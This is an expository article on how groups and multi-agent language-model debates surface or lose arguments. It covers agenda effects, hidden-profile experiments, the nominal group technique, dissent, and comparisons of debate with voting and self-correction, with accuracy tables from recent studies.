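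| Dimension | Order of the sites | Ranking that changes | Site that wins every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A, B, C | C, A, B becomes C, B, A | B |
| Opening date | B, C, A | A, B, C becomes A, C, B | C |
| Distance from the centre | C, A, B | B, C, A becomes B, A, C | A |

Each dimension removes the cycle and makes a different site win. The order of the votes no longer matters, but whoever persuades the council to think in terms of cost has as much influence as a chair who chooses the order. Focusing on cost can be justified. If it is the most important difference between the sites, a member who comes to see this has learned something. She has learned less if the briefing mentioned only costs and nobody asked about opening dates.

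Agreement on one dimension may not last either. Ali and colleagues' theorem suggests that a chair who cannot get her way on a single issue has a reason to add others. To keep the benefits of a shared dimension, a group may have to insist on deciding some issues separately, but it would then lose the chance to find compromises between them.

### Fixed views and unvoiced arguments

The theorems about voting take members' views as given, so voicing every argument does not always stop the agenda from determining the result. If the council members discuss everything they know about the sites and keep their original rankings, the cycle remains, and the chair can still choose the winner.

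A group may also rely on a narrow selection of arguments even when the order of votes doesn't affect its decision. The four members with seven arguments all prefer A before they talk, and no order of voting would change that. They are wrong because of what they haven't told each other, which none of these theorems covers.

Real agendas also affect what members say, and so what they think. An experimenter could study this by giving similar groups the same connected questions in different orders, then comparing the groups' decisions and their members' private views. If only the decisions differed, List's model would be a good explanation. If private views differed too, the order would probably have changed which arguments members heard or how they weighed them.

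In the court's case, that could change the verdict. Suppose the judges first agree that the contract was valid, then that the defendant owes nothing. It follows that she did not break the contract, so the two judges who think she did have no occasion to explain why. In List's model this makes no difference, because no explanation could change the second judge's mind. In a real court, an explanation might convince him that she broke the contract. Majorities would then answer yes to all three questions, and she would owe damages regardless of the order in which the judges considered them.

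## Procedures for bringing out missing arguments

A group can reorganize its discussion in many ways, each of which repairs only some failures. The table shows which failures each of the main procedures can repair.

| Why the group doesn't weigh an argument | What can help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the group has it | Add people or models that know different things, or search outside the group | Newcomers may have the same blind spots |
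| A member has it but doesn't mention it | Have members write lists before talking, or ask quiet members for facts | Members may not realize which facts matter |
| A member hides it for fear of disapproval | Collect arguments and votes privately, or ask for honest dissent | No help if she has already changed her mind |
| A member trusts the others' judgement over her own | Have everyone record a view before hearing the others | She may still defer in the final vote |
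| The group commits itself too early | Vote simultaneously, include someone who disagrees, or set a minimum length | Members may fill the extra time with repetition |
| The group loses it after somebody raises it | Keep a list of arguments in view, or in every agent's prompt | Important items can get lost in a long list |
| The agenda has already removed the option | Let members add options and reopen decisions | Decisions may never become final |

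### Writing before talking

The nominal group technique, which the management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced in 1971, separates collecting ideas from judging them:

1. Members silently write down their ideas.
2. They take turns to read out one idea at a time, and a facilitator adds each new one to a list that everyone can see. Nobody comments yet.
3. The group goes through the list and clarifies each item.
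4. Members privately rank or rate the items, and the facilitator combines the results.

In the example of the four members, each person would write down four arguments, making sixteen entries. Twelve of these would be for A1, A2 and A3. The final list would include each argument only once, however many people know it, so it would have three arguments for A and four for B.

The technique works only if members write down nearly everything they know. In the sampling model, B wins 8 percent of the time if members mention each argument with probability 0.3, and 82 percent of the time if they mention each with probability 0.8. Writing in silence could plausibly raise the probability of mentioning an argument that much, because members don't have to compete for a turn to speak.

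Experiments on brainstorming support this. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularized brainstorming, claimed that people think of more ideas in a group. From 1958, researchers tested his claim by comparing groups that talked together with "nominal groups" of the same size, whose members worked separately and whose lists were then combined. The nominal groups usually produced more ideas.

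In 1987, the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe tested three explanations for why people produce fewer ideas when they talk in a group than when they work alone. Members might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or block one another because only one person can speak at a time. To test blocking, Diehl and Stroebe put participants in separate rooms with lights that showed when somebody else was speaking. Participants who had to wait for silence produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked, even when the ones waiting could not hear the others. Blocking therefore seemed to cause most of the loss.

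Language-model agents avoid blocking in the first round of an ordinary debate because they all write at once. Blocking could still affect agents that take turns in a chat with a limited number of messages.

Having people write down their ideas before discussion gives a group more to consider, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe found in 2006 that nominal groups, whose members work alone, produced more ideas and more original ones than groups that talked, but then selected ideas that were no better.

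### Assigned and genuine dissent

A devil's advocate is a member whose job is to argue against the group's preferred option. Janis recommended the role to protect against groupthink. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups of business students that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus.

Someone who truly disagrees seems to help more than an assigned devil's advocate. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with several versions of the assigned role and found that groups came up with more and better solutions when the dissenter was sincere. One likely reason is that members can dismiss an assigned advocate's objections as part of the role. The advocate may also argue badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026)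 cites research in which people who had to argue for something they did not believe gave superficial, less persuasive arguments.

In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to reduce the groups' tendency to look mainly for information that supported their preference.

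In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' 2006 experiment, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates and could identify the best one only by pooling their facts. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members disagreed chose the best one significantly more often, even when all three preferred a wrong candidate, and more often still if one member already preferred the best one. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups in which all three members disagreed with one another.

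The most informative groups are those in which everyone began with a wrong preference, because no dissenter favored the right answer. Disagreement helped mainly by making groups discuss the information more intensively, and partly by making the discussion less biased. But disagreement had no such benefit in Stasser and Titus's experiment.

A language model can write a fluent case for either side, so it might make a better devil's advocate than a reluctant colleague. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues added an AI devil's advocate to human teams predicting risks. The devil's advocate could improve the teams' decisions, but only under some conditions. Fluency is also a danger when the group is already right. In Hao and colleagues' tests, plausible wrong arguments misled agents more often than other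 messages did.

### Controlling who speaks and when

*Consilience*, from August 2026, takes a different approach to groups of AI agents. A separate program runs the discussion of a hidden-profile task. Each turn works as follows:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is.
2. The program calculates the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, how much the last message repeated, how much new evidence it added, and whether the group is agreeing too early.
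3. It chooses one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a fact that nobody has mentioned, or list the facts that best separate the options.
4. It chooses a speaker. The first two requests go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.
5. The chosen agent posts a message, and all the agents update their beliefs.

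The simplest version chooses requests by fixed rules. For example, one rule triggers a request for a challenge when the group is confident but the last message added little evidence. The request goes to the agent that disagrees most, so it is closer to inviting a real dissenter than to appointing a devil's advocate.

The discussion ends after a fixed number of turns or when a stopping rule applies, and the agents then vote. The table shows average accuracy on HiddenBench across 15 models.

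| Procedure | Correct group decisions |
|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 8.3% |
| Discussion in a fixed speaking order | 28.5% |
| All agents have all the facts but don't discuss them | 73.1% |
| Discussion controlled by fixed rules | 84.3% |

The paper's headline comparison, 83 percent against 26, covers 12 models and adds a statistical check on each request. It is probably less fair, because the controlled scores are all close to multiples of 1/45, which suggests they cover only 45 of the 65 tasks.

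For this check, the program tries out every possible request, including the agents' reactions, and replaces its first choice if another request does much better. With four agents and four requests, this takes four trial messages and sixteen belief reports per turn. Under certain assumptions, the method guarantees that the first choice will usually be close to the best. But the program ranks requests by its own score for the state of the discussion, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the final answer is right.

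Agents in controlled discussion did better than agents who had all the facts. This is less surprising than it looks, because the agents with all the facts could not discuss them, and discussion also helped fully informed agents in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Much of the benefit may come from just asking for facts. When the researchers removed one request at a time, accuracy fell most without the one that asks quiet agents to list their facts. It also fell substantially without the request for unmentioned facts, while removing the challenge had only a modest effect. Choosing at random among the requests that passed the check worked almost as well as following the program's choice. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a structured protocol improves accuracy. A researcher could test whether the controller itself matters by keeping the fixed speaking order and asking every agent for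 an unmentioned fact on each turn.

The gain was smaller on a set of travel-planning tasks that the researchers generated with a language model. There, the best controller was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fixed speaking order. That controller could decide when to stop the discussion and vote. A similar controller that couldn't do this was right 62 percent of the time, so continuing the discussion may sometimes have made answers less accurate.

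### Mixing models and assigning roles

Different models might supply arguments that copies of one model would all miss. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) cites several papers arguing that mixed groups do better because their members reason differently and make different mistakes. But in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), groups that mixed small models mostly scored between the best and the worst groups of identical models. Someone who knew which model was best would usually have done better to use three copies of it.

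Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different models. Each team produced nine answers over three rounds of debate. For the vote, the same models gave nine answers independently, and the majority answer won. Averaged over four kinds of question, debate was right 88.4 percent of the time and voting 89.4 percent. A team's accuracy depended on how capable its members were, not on how much they differed.

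Mixed teams overturned 64 percent of the wrong majorities in the first round, compared with 43 percent for teams of identical models. This may be because a capable model outvoted by two weaker ones has a good chance of convincing them, whereas a model outvoted by two copies of itself has no advantage over them. But using different models also improves a vote among the nine answers, so correcting more majorities did not make debate the better procedure.

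Ferreira and colleagues also gave copies of one model different personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Debate among three nearly identical personas was 4 to 7 points less accurate than debate without personas on school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. More varied personas also lowered accuracy, but by less. These personas were deliberately odd, so the result is weak evidence about useful roles such as "check the sources".

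Assigning roles may help more with open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested groups of different models on creative tasks. Ordinary debate produced higher-quality work than voting, scoring 85.6 against 79.2 in one comparison, but its results varied less between sessions. Giving each agent a different perspective on the task kept most of the gain in quality and produced more varied results than voting did.

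Training may also help agents use what they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained small models for debate. One mixed team of these models gained an average of 5 points from debating and improved on all four of its tests.

### Detecting premature agreement

Many groups discuss questions with no known right answer, so they cannot check afterwards whether they agreed too soon. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that use only the record of a debate. Engagement is how much agents change their positions, and responsiveness is how often they move towards the others. Both give more weight to a change if another model judges the reasoning behind it to be good. Influence asymmetry shows whether agents mostly move towards one dominant member.

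A fourth measure, balance, is meant to detect premature agreement. Disagreement in a round is the standard deviation of the agents' positions on a scale from −2 to +2. Over *T* rounds:

balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (*T* − 2))

A reversal is a point where disagreement stops falling and starts rising, or the other way round. The table shows three debates without reversals.

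| Disagreement in rounds 1 to 4 | What happens | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | Agents come together gradually | 0.67 |
| 1.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | Agents come together in a single round | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | Agents nearly agree from the start and never move | 1 |

The last two rows show problems with balance as a measure. Agents who agree in one round because somebody revealed a decisive fact score zero. A group that starts out almost unanimous and never examines its view gets a perfect score, although its engagement would be low. Anyone using balance therefore has to read it alongside the other measures.

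Pitre and colleagues asked people which of two debates showed better deliberation. The average of the process measures matched people's choices in 70 to 75 percent of pairs, while a measure of whether the agents reached consensus matched them in only 51 to 57 percent. But the researchers had told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which explains some of the agreement with the process measures.

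They also tested the measures on 100 questions with known answers. When most agents began with a wrong answer, debates that scored well on process recovered 74 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for debates that scored badly. This difference is again partly built into the measures, because a group can recover only if agents change their answers, and the engagement measure counts those changes.

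The premature-consensus score in *Consilience* considers evidence as well as agreement. It is zero unless the group's average confidence in its leading option is above 0.7, the last message added little new evidence, and the discussion is still in its early turns. Otherwise:

premature consensus = confidence in the leading option × (1 − new evidence in the last message)

If the agents put an average probability of 0.8 on East Town and the last message is rated 0.1 for new evidence, the combined score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. A decisive fact would bring the combined score down to zero, even if it made everyone agree at once. A high score shows only that the group is confident without having heard much new evidence, so an agent could still have a fact it hasn't shared.

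### Voting instead of talking

Many published gains from multi-agent debate may come from having several answers to vote on. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this by comparing the majority answer before and after debate in groups of five identical agents on seven sets of questions.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
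| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting was more accurate than the two-round debate, although it used only a third as many answers. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from arithmetic, where voting was right 99 percent of the time and debate 76 percent, and the two procedures are almost exactly equal on the other six sets. For Llama, voting stays about 2.5 points ahead even when arithmetic is excluded.

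Choi and colleagues explain the result with the martingale model. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 6 to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It reads five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If all the agents hold the same belief, the agent will on average see three right answers and two wrong ones. Its weights become 9 and 6, and its probability of being right is still 0.6. In a particular debate it may see four right answers and improve, or only two and get worse, but these changes cancel out on average.

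Agreement can make a group's vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If they all converge on one answer and their average accuracy stays at 80 percent, the majority is also right only 80 percent of the time, because the vote no longer cancels out individual mistakes.

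The agents in this model count answers and never evaluate reasons, so the theorem assumes rather than proves that reasons make no difference. The experiments are better evidence of this, because their agents could read each other's reasoning and still gained nothing on average.

Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to protect right answers. When a program with the answer key locked in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average rose to between 82 and 84 percent. In another version, which didn't need the key, they made agents favour the majority's answer. That raised the average to about 76 percent, better than ordinary debate but no better than taking a vote before the debate. Favouring the majority would also make a hidden profile harder to solve, because the majority starts out wrong in that kind of problem.

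### Revising alone

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026), by Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna, tested whether agents benefit from reading each other's work or just from having another try. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened versions of their reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer, and in a third condition, each read solutions to unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten agents, so even "isolated" self-correction combined ten answers.

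| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Academic subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
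| Academic subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction beat debate in every row, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), mainly because every agent had to read nine other agents' responses. For Qwen, even solutions to unrelated mathematics problems helped more than teammates' solutions to the same problem. The unrelated solutions may have contained useful methods, but they could not lead agents to a shared wrong answer.

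The most extreme result was Ministral's in mathematics, where self-correction succeeded and debate failed on a third of its attempts. In 96 percent of those, at least one agent had begun the debate with the right answer. A technical fault may explain some of these failures. The researchers found that a limit of 350 tokens often cut Ministral off on the academic questions before it could state an answer in the required form, so they raised the limit to 1,024 for those questions but kept it at 350 for mathematics.

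Ferreira and colleagues found a similar problem in their own tests. Some debates grew longer than the models could read, and the software silently dropped part of the text. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before they corrected this, and about the same as voting afterwards. Across 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds matched a vote among nine independent answers on mathematics and general knowledge, but scored 2.3 points lower on common-sense questions.

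These studies mostly tested small models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. Still, they give good reason to compare debate with a vote that uses the same amount of compute before recommending it.

### What a vote cannot do

In nearly all of these comparisons, every agent received the same question and information. The agents had no private facts to pool, so discussion could help only by correcting mistakes, and voting also corrects many mistakes.

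A vote can only select an answer that somebody gives. The four members all start out favoring A, so no way of counting their votes would produce B. In the HiddenBench tests in *Consilience*, voting without discussion was right 8 percent of the time, and even a poorly organized discussion raised this to 29 percent. The human groups that chose the best job candidate, although no member had preferred that person, also could not have done so by voting without discussion.

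Discussion can also help when the right answer is in the minority but is easy to check. A vote would discard that answer, but in discussion a member who points to a decisive fact or an arithmetic mistake may convince the others. For this to happen, agents who hold the minority answer must state it, and the others must consider it seriously. The threshold model in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* suggests that the right answer has a better chance if each agent reads only one colleague's answer at a time, because a lone right answer then counts as the majority view for whoever reads it. Conformity then spreads right answers as readily as wrong ones, and the model no longer has a critical withholding rate.

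Reducing the number of colleagues may not be enough in practice. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen agents doing mathematics adopted the most common answer 73 percent of the time when they read nine colleagues and 69 percent of the time when they read two. Their accuracy never exceeded that of self-correction. But the smallest number tested was two, and the model's prediction applies only to one colleague.

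A group has a stronger reason to talk when its members have different information than when they have all read the same file. Unanimity before discussion doesn't show that they have the same information, because members can also be unanimous in a hidden profile, where facts that favor the best option are scattered among them.

### Time, false balance and deadlock

Collecting every argument takes time. If eight people each read out ten ideas, the group has up to eighty items to clarify before it can rank them. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate among agents took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting on the same number of answers. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers, so a designer could often stop there.

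Procedures that encourage dissent can also make a weak case look as good as a strong one. Suppose there are eight sound arguments for A and two for B. A devil's advocate who has to answer every point may come up with six more arguments for B, all poor. Members who only count arguments will see a tie. A list has the same problem, since a trivial objection takes up as much space as a serious one. Having members rate each argument privately helps only if they can tell a good argument from a poor one.

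Dissent can also prevent a group from deciding. When Li and colleagues told agents to oppose every claim, no group reached a correct majority. In political debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, mixed groups sustained more disagreement than groups of identical agents, but their final positions were less stable and their satisfaction scores rose less. Similarly, in Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan's experiment with people, the consensus groups made worse recommendations, but their members were happier with the decision and more willing to work together again.

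A group can limit the risk of deadlock by agreeing beforehand when it will vote. It can then reach a decision without dissenters having to give in, and it can record their unanswered arguments in case it needs to reconsider.
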